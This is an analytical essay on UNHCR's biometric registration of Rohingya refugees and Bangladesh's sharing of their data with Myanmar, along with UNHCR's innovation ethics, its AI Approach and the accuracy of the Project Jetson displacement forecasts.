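The registration system did not offer "Rohingya" as an ethnic identity. It offered "Myanmar nationals", although Myanmar denies the Rohingya citizenship. Madianou compares this to Myanmar's 2014 census, which labelled them "Bengali". The Smart Card also omitted the name and labelled its holder a "Forcibly Displaced Myanmar National/Person of Concern to UNHCR". The Bangladeshi government uses the first half of this phrase instead of "refugee", according to the EU's asylum agency in *Passport procedures for persons of Rohingya origin* (EUAA, 2026). UNHCR says it pressed for the full phrase and for a written commitment on the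 card against forced return. It seems to have accepted the government's label and obtained some protection with it.

In November 2018 groups of refugees went on strike. They feared that Bangladesh would give their data to Myanmar and send them back, and they objected to the omission of the name "Rohingya" from their ID cards and to the lack of consultation. Madianou writes that police responded to the strike with violence and that registration continued the next day.

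Madianou warned in 2019 that the registry could reach Myanmar and be used to return people against their will. The strikers had said the same, and a Bangladeshi minister had said in 2017 that the government was recording the Rohingya because it wanted them to go home. Madianou was right about the danger, but Bangladesh had already sent Myanmar a first list of 8,032 names in February 2018, before the joint exercise began. Myanmar accepted 374 of them, according to *Myanmar Approves Fewer Than 400 Rohingya Refugees For First Round of Repatriations*.

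### Human Rights Watch's findings and UNHCR's reply

In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. UNHCR confirmed that the data on the lists from 2019 onwards, including thumbprint images, came from the joint exercise. It said it had played no part in drawing up the lists.

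Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said that UNHCR staff took their data without first mentioning that it could be shared with Myanmar. After leaving the registration centre, one noticed on a printed receipt that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing. The receipt was only in English, which three of the 24 could read. The one refugee whom staff asked for permission felt unable to refuse for fear of losing the Smart Card.

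UNHCR's policy requires a data protection impact assessment before it makes an arrangement like this. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not done a "full-fledged" one, only several risk assessments. These apparently left out Bangladesh's forced returns of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s, which UNHCR had tacitly condoned. UNHCR's handbook also warns against linking registration for aid with registration for return, because refugees may think they must register for return to get aid. UNHCR answered that this rule did not apply because it had only asked about an eligibility check, but refugees could misunderstand that in the same way.

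UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, it said staff had told each family why it was being registered and had "separately and expressly asked" for consent to Bangladesh sharing the data with Myanmar. It said that families who refused were still registered and kept the same services, and that the data would establish that refugees had lived in Myanmar and had a right to return. UNHCR also told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm to refugees, though it accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

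The right of return is a serious argument because most Rohingya have no papers to prove where they come from, and official recognition as former residents could help them if return ever becomes safe. UNHCR therefore needed to explain the choice carefully, but its public statements were confusing. On a Rohingya radio show in September 2018, a UNHCR officer denied any link between the Smart Card and repatriation, then said that Bangladesh would share some information about people and their villages with Myanmar.

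The 24 interviews cannot show how many refugees staff failed to ask. Twenty-one interviewees were on lists of people Myanmar had accepted, compared with about 5 percent of everyone whose name Bangladesh had submitted. They had gone into hiding because they feared a forced return, and most were recalling a conversation from a year or more earlier. UNHCR is better placed to answer this because its form recorded "yes" or "no", but it did not tell Human Rights Watch how many people had refused.

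The number of names on the lists equals about 97 percent of the 852,701 people registered by mid-2021. This suggests that either very few people refused, which would be surprising after a strike over this issue, or Bangladesh listed people who had refused. The comparison is rough because the lists and the total date from different times, and some early names came from the government's own registration.

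By 2021, no forced returns from the camps had followed. Attempts to begin repatriation in November 2018 and August 2019 failed because almost nobody on the lists wanted to go.

### The lists and the data up to 2026

Myanmar has continued to check the names. It had accepted about 42,000 people by early 2021 and 180,000 by April 2025, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar confirms 180,000 Rohingyas eligible for repatriation*. BNI's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation* reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister told parliament the figure was 253,964 by January 2026.

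By the end of July 2026, Myanmar had checked 426,545 of 828,824 people and accepted 308,797 as former residents, according to AP's *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). It could not verify 113,507 and accused 4,241 of terrorist activities. Returns have not begun. Myanmar says it is waiting for better security in Rakhine, the Rohingya's home state. The Arakan Army, a rebel force, now controls much of the state.

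These results partly support UNHCR's argument, since a government that calls the Rohingya "Bengalis" has now recognized more than 300,000 of them as former residents. For the 113,507, however, the process may have created an official record against their claim to return. The 4,241 would risk arrest if they went back, which one refugee interviewed by Human Rights Watch had feared. UNHCR's monitoring up to 2021 does not show what might happen to them now.

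In 2025 UNHCR told Biometric Update that it "does not share Rohingya refugees' biometric data" with Myanmar, and said this included data from the joint exercise. The statement may be literally true, but it omits that Bangladesh gave Myanmar thumbprint images from that exercise.

According to UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh, the 2018 agreement commits both sides not to give refugees' personal details to Myanmar unless UNHCR judges conditions suitable for return and the person has decided to go. Neither condition was met for the hundreds of thousands of people on the lists. Unless the agreement has an exception for eligibility checks, Bangladesh broke it, and UNHCR defended the result. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it could not release the agreement's text without the government's permission.

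Some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who refused to register lost food aid in the 2025 dispute over biometric checks. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) puts their number at 300 to 400 families, many of whom had lived in the camps since the early 1990s. UNHCR said they could still use health care and schools, but a refugee representative said that clinics had turned people away. The loss of aid does not contradict UNHCR's 2021 assurance, which was about refusing to let data be shared with Myanmar, but it does show why a refugee might doubt that refusing was safe.

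Bangladeshi authorities have also gained wider access to the data. In March 2025 an election official announced that UNHCR had agreed to share it with the Election Commission, according to DigiBangla Tech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database* (2025). A new government database, planned for 2026, extends access to seven bodies, including the foreign ministry and the passport department. UNHCR warns refugees in its *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* that refusing to have their data processed may lead to deregistration and the loss of aid. It adds that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar.

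UNHCR has limited power to enforce such a promise. In the first quarter of 2026, while Bangladesh kept its border closed, UNHCR recorded 778 incidents of refoulement, the forced return of people to danger, and its interventions succeeded in 9 percent of cases. No evidence connects these incidents to the lists.

The new database has already caused trouble for Bangladeshis, much as the refugee records did for citizens in Kenya. Mizanur Rahman, 21, could not get a passport in July 2026 because the passport office matched his fingerprints to the Rohingya records. His father had registered the family to get relief. Prothom Alo found that about 1,000 people have applied to be removed from the records. UNHCR says it will remove those whose citizenship the government confirms.

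### Does the case need a colonial explanation?

Most of these events have a simpler explanation. Bangladesh wanted the refugees to leave, UNHCR could work there only with the government's agreement, and refugees needed the card to get food. These facts are enough to explain the combined registration, the weak consent and the wording on the card. Bangladesh chose to send the lists and Myanmar chose how to use them. Both countries had been under British rule, and there is no sign that any company profited from the lists. The lists also did not depend on new technology. Bangladesh sent non-digital thumbprint images, and it had forced Rohingya back decades before UNHCR had iris scanners.

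Madianou could reply that this history supports her argument, because new tools have renewed an old inequality. The colonial account also addresses why aid agencies answer to donors and governments more than to refugees, which the simpler account takes for granted. But it adds little to an explanation of what happened in these camps, where the strikers foresaw the danger from what they knew of Bangladesh and Myanmar.

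Bot Populi criticizes Madianou for giving too little attention to how non-citizenship affects people in refugee camps. The passport cases support the view that citizenship explains more than she allows. A Bangladeshi in the Rohingya database can ask a local councillor for help and get out by proving citizenship, while a Rohingya refugee who objects to the database may lose registration and aid.

The choice of explanation affects the remedy. York reads the book as a mandate to halt certain experiments, but halting biometrics would not have stopped the first list. Human Rights Watch more practically proposes collecting data for aid separately from data for return, explaining the risks, and letting people withdraw consent later.

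Madianou concedes that technocolonialism is a matter of degree and that not all innovations are problematic. *Rethinking digital humanitarianism*, a Monash Lens article whose author did fieldwork in the Bangladeshi camps, uses Madianou's theory but also accepts that digital tools can speed up aid and reunite families. The concession is sensible, but Madianou gives no rule for telling a harmless project from a colonial one. The theory counts biometrics as harmful whether they fail or succeed, so it is hard to see what result would count against it.

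Comparing how UNHCR registers different groups of refugees could test Madianou's argument. If UNHCR registers aid-dependent Ukrainians on the same terms as Rohingya, dependence on aid matters more than colonial history. If it gives Ukrainians a choice that it denies Rohingya when host governments apply similar pressure, Madianou's argument becomes much stronger. The claim about extraction would be weaker if most refugees chose biometrics even when they had an equally quick alternative and lost nothing by using it.

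## How UNHCR and its innovation staff have answered

UNHCR has replied directly to some critics, including Human Rights Watch on the Rohingya lists and Access Now on iris payments in Jordan. Its innovation staff have mostly responded to the general charge that aid agencies experiment on refugees, and they do not mention Jacobsen, Madianou or Molnar in their best-known replies.

### "We never test technologies on people"

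"We never test technologies on people. We design solutions with people," Hovig Etyemezian, the head of the Innovation Service, said at the AI for Good Summit in Geneva in July 2025. Etyemezian, who named no critic, made this denial in GZERO Media's *AI innovations that tackle the global refugee crisis*, an interview presented in partnership with Microsoft.

The strongest form of the argument is that refugees who help choose and design a tool are partners in a trial rather than its subjects. They know which problems matter and can warn staff about risks that headquarters would miss. Afghans in Peshawar had no such role, but the Innovation Service did not exist then and has not run biometric registration since. For UNHCR as a whole, "never" is wrong, since the agency itself used the phrase "experimental iris testing".

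The Service's own language also makes the denial hard to take literally. In 2019 UNHCR described its experimentation as "embracing risk, testing things out, and learning what works for whom, and where". Three months after Etyemezian's statement, UNHCR told applicants to its data fund that it wanted a safe space to test ideas and "accept that some will fail".

The two positions are compatible if the Service tests technology only with people who have agreed to take part. Getting that agreement is easy in a workshop but harder once a tool is in use. A dozen refugees may help design a chatbot, but they cannot consent on behalf of the thousands who later rely on it.

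### An ethics for experiments

The Service had raised the ethical problem itself ten years earlier. UNHCR's *Humanitarian innovation ethics. Get some* (2015) compares humanitarian innovation to "flying by the seat of your pants" and calls for a system of ethics. It makes five suggestions:

- Consult field staff from the outset.
- Make the ethics easy to understand and apply.
- Keep humanitarian principles central, but add new ones that suit innovation.
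- Accept that new partners will share responsibility.
- Teach the ethics and exchange experience.

The post came out two years before *Do no harm*, so it cannot be a reply to that paper. It calls for ethics that refugees can understand, but none of its five suggestions gives refugees a part in writing them.

A later proposal, which did more for refugees, grew out of a project by the Community Technology Empowerment Network (CTEN), a refugee-led group in northern Uganda. CTEN had opened an information centre in the Rhino Camp settlement while thousands of people a day were arriving from South Sudan. Its staff bought a generator with their own money, appealed for laptops and volunteers, and taught people to use web browsers. CTEN showed the work to the Innovation Service in early 2017, and the two then became partners.

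Peter Batali, Ajoma Christopher and Katie Drew drew five principles from this experience in the Stanford Social Innovation Review:

1. **Collaborate authentically and build intentional partnerships.** Residents helped decide what the centre would offer online, when it would open and what its terms of use would be. One thing they wanted was sports results, which an aid agency might have overlooked.
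2. **Avoid technocratic language.** Terms like "ideation" shut people out. CTEN told residents from the start that the centre might fail.
3. **Don't assume caution is best.** People regret a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act, so agencies should also count the cost of doing nothing. Without the centre, families would have struggled to trace relatives and charge their phones.
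4. **Choose participants based on values.** CTEN began with a handful of people who believed in the centre, and a more diverse group joined over time.
5. **Monitor community feedback and adapt.** Feedback sometimes arrives as rumour, so staff need to listen informally too, and adjust or stop an experiment that does harm.

The paper does not name Jacobsen, Madianou or Molnar, but the trial answers part of Madianou's argument well. Refugees started the centre before UNHCR was involved and kept control of it, so this was hardly a case of outsiders bringing a product to a camp to try it out.

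The third principle conflicts with *Do no harm*, which argues that emergencies already make inaction look worse than an unproven method. Both biases are plausible, and which one to guard against should depend on how much harm a failure would do. Residents would have lost a place to get online if the centre had failed, whereas a false match in Peshawar could deprive a family of months of food.

Batali, Christopher and Drew also advise against the phrase "experimenting on" and want agencies to test with communities instead. Etyemezian draws the same distinction. The distinction was real at Rhino Camp, where anyone who disliked the centre could stay away, but saying "with" instead of "on" would make no difference to a refugee in a food queue who could not refuse.

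The authors acknowledge that their approach is based on one experience and that its wider use needs testing. CTEN had no formal ethics rules for the trial, and they think it acted ethically largely because its leaders shared a culture and history with the residents, which UNHCR's headquarters cannot rely on.

### The AI Approach and data protection

UNHCR published its AI Approach in August 2025 (UNHCR, 2025). It has five principles: respect ethics and human rights, build in responsibility from the design stage, centre AI on people, govern it well internally, and work with partners. Under the second, which is the most concrete, teams should assess an AI system's risks and impact before they build it, check the data and model for bias, keep humans in charge, and watch for unintended effects. UNHCR also promises that displaced people will help design its AI projects.

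All the enforcement is internal:

- The Transformation Governance Board oversees digital projects, including AI.
- The High-level AI Working Group sets strategic direction.
- The Emerging Technology Reference Group brings together senior managers and technical experts.
- The Architecture Review Board checks security, compatibility with other systems and the capacity to grow.
- The chief information security officer keeps a register of applications.

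UNHCR also has a mandatory risk review, and in August 2025 it was still setting up a coordinating function for AI. With these arrangements, UNHCR could well catch a badly built system. But the AI Approach gives no outside body the power to enforce it and has no procedure for a refugee to refuse an AI tool or appeal its results.

The omission matters most for a use of AI that UNHCR lists under "oversight". UNHCR uses models to look for anomalies in registration, beneficiary and resettlement data, partly to detect refugees who misrepresent themselves. It registers about 100,000 refugees a month. If a model wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, 1,000 people a month would come under suspicion. Human review, which the Afghan iris system did not allow, should catch many of these errors, but refugees can correct a misunderstanding only if someone tells them about it.

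For personal data, the AI Approach relies on UNHCR's 2015 policy and 2018 guidance, and on a General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy from 2022. The 2015 policy lets people ask to see and correct their data and object to its use. These rights help someone whose file is wrong, but are little help to someone whose camp runs short of food after a bad forecast, because the forecast may contain no personal data.

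UNHCR asks others for more accountability than it provides for its own anomaly checks. On its website, it calls for "clear accountability mechanisms for AI-driven decisions", and in the AI Approach it promises to flag AI systems that deny people due process. UNHCR would meet the same standard by adding an appeal procedure for its anomaly checks.

### The experts UNHCR consulted

UNHCR's most direct response to a named critic was an invitation. In June 2023 it asked ten experts, including Jacobsen, about its policy on registration, identity management and biometrics. In the University of Copenhagen's *Senior Researcher* (2023), Jacobsen explained the concerns in order:

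- **Before collection:** refugees may think that refusing to give fingerprints will cost them aid, so their consent may not be informed.
- **During storage:** UNHCR has to secure millions of records, decide who can see them, and make sure refugees know about any sharing.
- **Afterwards:** UNHCR was keeping the data indefinitely, and many people questioned the need for this.

Jacobsen advised UNHCR to consider how long it needed the data and whether it needed biometrics from everyone it helped. Jacobsen also credited UNHCR with revising its registration policies to protect biometric data better and with taking technical measures. Those changes came before the consultation, so they cannot have resulted from it.

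It is unclear which advice UNHCR took. Its use of biometrics has kept spreading and it now plans remote facial checks, so it does not seem to have taken the advice to collect less data. It could still have improved its consent process or limited data storage, and a published response to the ten experts would show whether it did.

UNHCR has also supported public debate. Its innovation and digital staff wrote a foreword to Forced Migration Review's *Digital disruption and displacement* (2024) and welcomed "critical discussions with academia" and with refugees. The issue includes an article on technocolonialism and biometrics. The foreword does not respond to that article, but UNHCR deserves credit for helping to fund an issue that prints such criticism. In December 2025 UNHCR published a human rights study by a law professor, Gilbert's *Utilising AI and Emerging Technologies in Humanitarian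 Operations* (2025), in its own research series.

### How Project Jetson worked

Project Jetson is a good test of these replies because the Innovation Service published so much about it. In 2011, drought and conflict drove nearly 2,000 Somalis a day into UNHCR's camps in Ethiopia. Holmstrom reports in *Project Jetson*, a University of Notre Dame case study, that the team at Dollo Ado spent its yearly budget for nutritional screening and protection within a few months. When drought returned in 2017, field staff asked for a way to predict arrivals, and the Service launched Jetson that May.

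The system worked in four steps:

1. Observers from partner agencies interviewed displaced people at checkpoints and camps. The project turned these interviews into monthly counts of arrivals for each of Somalia's 18 regions.
2. It added data on conflict, market prices, rainfall, river levels, vegetation, illness and driving distances.
3. Machine learning models looked for patterns that linked these data to later arrivals.
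4. The models forecast arrivals one month ahead, and a public map rated each region's expected displacement as moderate, high or critical.

UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative, later helped extend the forecasts to three months and built an internal dashboard for comparing models.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In 2019 the website for UNHCR's *Project Jetson* gave an accuracy of "75% to 99%" without explaining how UNHCR had calculated it. The site says that UNHCR chose models partly by how closely they fitted past data. If the accuracy figure also measured that fit, it was weak evidence of how well the models would predict the future.

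A later test gave much worse results. In *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) trained models on data up to the end of 2018 and tested them on data from January 2019 to August 2020. They compared the models with simple rules, such as predicting the average of all past arrivals. The measure below squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so a missed surge counts heavily.

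| Method | Error, 1 month ahead | Error, 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a basic neural network) | 6,288 people | 6,669 people |
| Average of all past arrivals | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 6,555 | 7,195 |
| Same number as last month | 8,594 | not given |

The best model's error was about twice the average number of arrivals, which was 3,255. The perceptron beat the simple average by about 2 percent when forecasting one month ahead, but the simple average beat every machine learning model when forecasting three months ahead. The LSTM's one-month error was only 1,377 on its training data, but that was a misleading guide to how well it would forecast.

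The models also failed to capture the full size of sudden surges, which were the reason for building Jetson. Part of the problem was that a month with no recorded arrivals could mean either that nobody had come or that no observer could get there. The modellers treated all such months as missing, which removed 53 percent of the months for Sanaag, the region that lost the most. Observers may have been absent where fighting was driving people out.

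Pham and Luengo-Oroz kept working on machine learning because an average cannot predict an unusual month, whereas a better model might. That is a sensible reason to continue the research, but not to move food based on the forecasts.

### What became of Jetson

In 2019 the Service hoped to take Jetson to other regions and give field offices a version they could run themselves. Three years later, Pham and Luengo-Oroz still said the models needed improvement before deployment. By the time of Holmstrom's study, the public map carried a warning that it was out of date, and the published comparison of forecasts with actual arrivals covered only April 2018 to April 2019.

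Holmstrom reports that, according to UNHCR, Jetson was accurate in 11 of the 18 regions in 2018. Holmstrom also suggests that early forecasts let UNHCR move resources in time and probably saved money. The study gives no example of a decision to move resources because of a forecast, and the later account of models awaiting deployment makes large savings doubtful.

In the AI Approach, UNHCR cites Jetson as part of its "long-standing history of using predictive analytics tools". But its project page still calls Jetson an "experiment", which is the fairest description. On the code-sharing site GitHub, UNHCR declines to endorse the accuracy of any advice based on Jetson's forecasts.

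Etyemezian's denial is quite convincing in the case of Jetson. The project used monthly totals for whole regions and did not require anyone to submit to a scan or lose a ration. The people interviewed at checkpoints may not have known that their answers would be used this way, which is a fair objection about consent. But the project tested a forecast much more than it tested people. If UNHCR had distributed aid according to the forecasts, errors would have harmed displaced people.

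### Could forecasts help states close borders?

Burcu Baykurt and Alphoncina Lyamuya are more worried about who else could use such forecasts. They argue that tracking and modelling refugee movements could help host governments make borders harder to cross. Unlike most critics of UNHCR, they studied the agency's predictive projects themselves. For *Making up the Predictable Border*, they interviewed people involved in two of the projects and analysed policy documents.

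For Jetson the danger was probably small. Any government could see its public map, but the map showed only broad levels of displacement by region, and the forecasts were poor. Governments can also close borders without a forecast. The objection is stronger for the global early warning system UNHCR is now developing, which is supposed to forecast the scale, timing and direction of displacement in detail. UNHCR wants to share these insights with partners, which include governments under its AI Approach. It could answer the objection directly by publishing rules on which governments can see which forecasts, and when.

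Lyamuya also reports that innovation staff regard their trials as safe because UNHCR's own humanitarian technologists and analysts run them. In-house work does give companies less control over refugees' data, and UNHCR staff are more likely to understand the risks of displacement. But a government could still misuse an accurate forecast, and colleagues may be slow to tell each other that a project has failed.

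Baykurt and Lyamuya identify three practices that help sustain the belief that a border can be predictable when the technology disappoints: officials look for new data, keep the work opaque and switch models quickly. Jetson fits the first and third, but calling it opaque is less fair, because the project shared its methods online and Pham and Luengo-Oroz published results unflattering to machine learning. Looking for better data is also a normal part of research. It becomes an excuse only if no result would persuade the team to stop, so the Service should decide in advance how far a model must outperform a simple average.

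### The projects UNHCR promoted in 2026

In UNHCR's *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026), a press release from 3 July, the agency promoted AI and data projects from its innovation funds and incubator. The release names no critic. The most likely harm from an error differs from project to project:

| Project | What an error could do |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of displacement in Somalia, and similar trials elsewhere | Send staff and supplies to the wrong place |
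| Simulation of returns to Ukraine | Distort plans for receiving returnees |
| Medicine stock forecasts in Tanzania | Leave a clinic without drugs |
| Fuel management in Burundi | Waste fuel or cause shortages |
| Tracing of relief items | Lose track of supplies |
| Generative AI for research on the laws of more than 200 countries | Mislead staff about refugees' rights |
| Analysis of delays in asylum procedures | Send staff to the wrong part of the process |

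None of these projects requires refugees to give fingerprints or accept an automated decision, so "test subjects" is a poor description of the refugees involved. The projects resemble the planning tools of a hospital or transport agency, though patients and passengers usually have more ways to complain. The anomaly checks on refugees' data are much closer to what Jacobsen criticizes, but the release does not mention them, perhaps only because another part of UNHCR runs them.

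Etyemezian is also more careful in the release than in the 2025 interview. "Innovating with AI also means knowing when not to use AI," Etyemezian says, adding that humans must continue to make the decisions that affect people's lives. UNHCR acknowledges that missing data, bias and sudden shocks make models less reliable, and it promises that humans will verify any model it deploys. Jetson's record supports this caution. The promise would be more convincing if UNHCR gave an example of a project it had stopped because refugees objected.

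### Can refugees stop a project or obtain redress?

The CTEN centre gave refugees real power because they ran it and nobody had to use it. The Service's fund for refugee-led organizations can offer similar power. In projects that UNHCR runs, refugees can advise and complain, but UNHCR decides whether to continue. Under the fifth CTEN principle, organizations should stop a trial that does harm, but they still make that decision themselves.

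Redress is even weaker because UNHCR is immune from national courts. Twigt argues that treating aid agencies' position as "exceptional" permits data practices that the law would otherwise forbid. UNHCR could keep its immunity but let an independent panel hear complaints, suspend technology trials and award compensation. This would address the charge of experimentation without accountability, made by Jacobsen, Sandvik and McDonald, better than another set of principles would.

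### AI and the funding cuts

UNHCR now cites its shrinking resources as a reason to use more AI. "We have to find smarter ways to protect people," Etyemezian said in the July 2026 release. This is a serious argument when the alternative is no service. In Iran, where most calls to UNHCR go unanswered, even an imperfect virtual assistant might help many people.

The safeguards also need staff to assess the risks, meet refugees and check what the models produce. An office that has too few staff to answer its phones will struggle to review a chatbot's answers. UNHCR's overall figures for its recent job cuts do not show how many of the lost posts were in innovation or data protection. The Service's grants have continued, so the cuts have not ended its trials, but it is not known whether they have weakened the checks.
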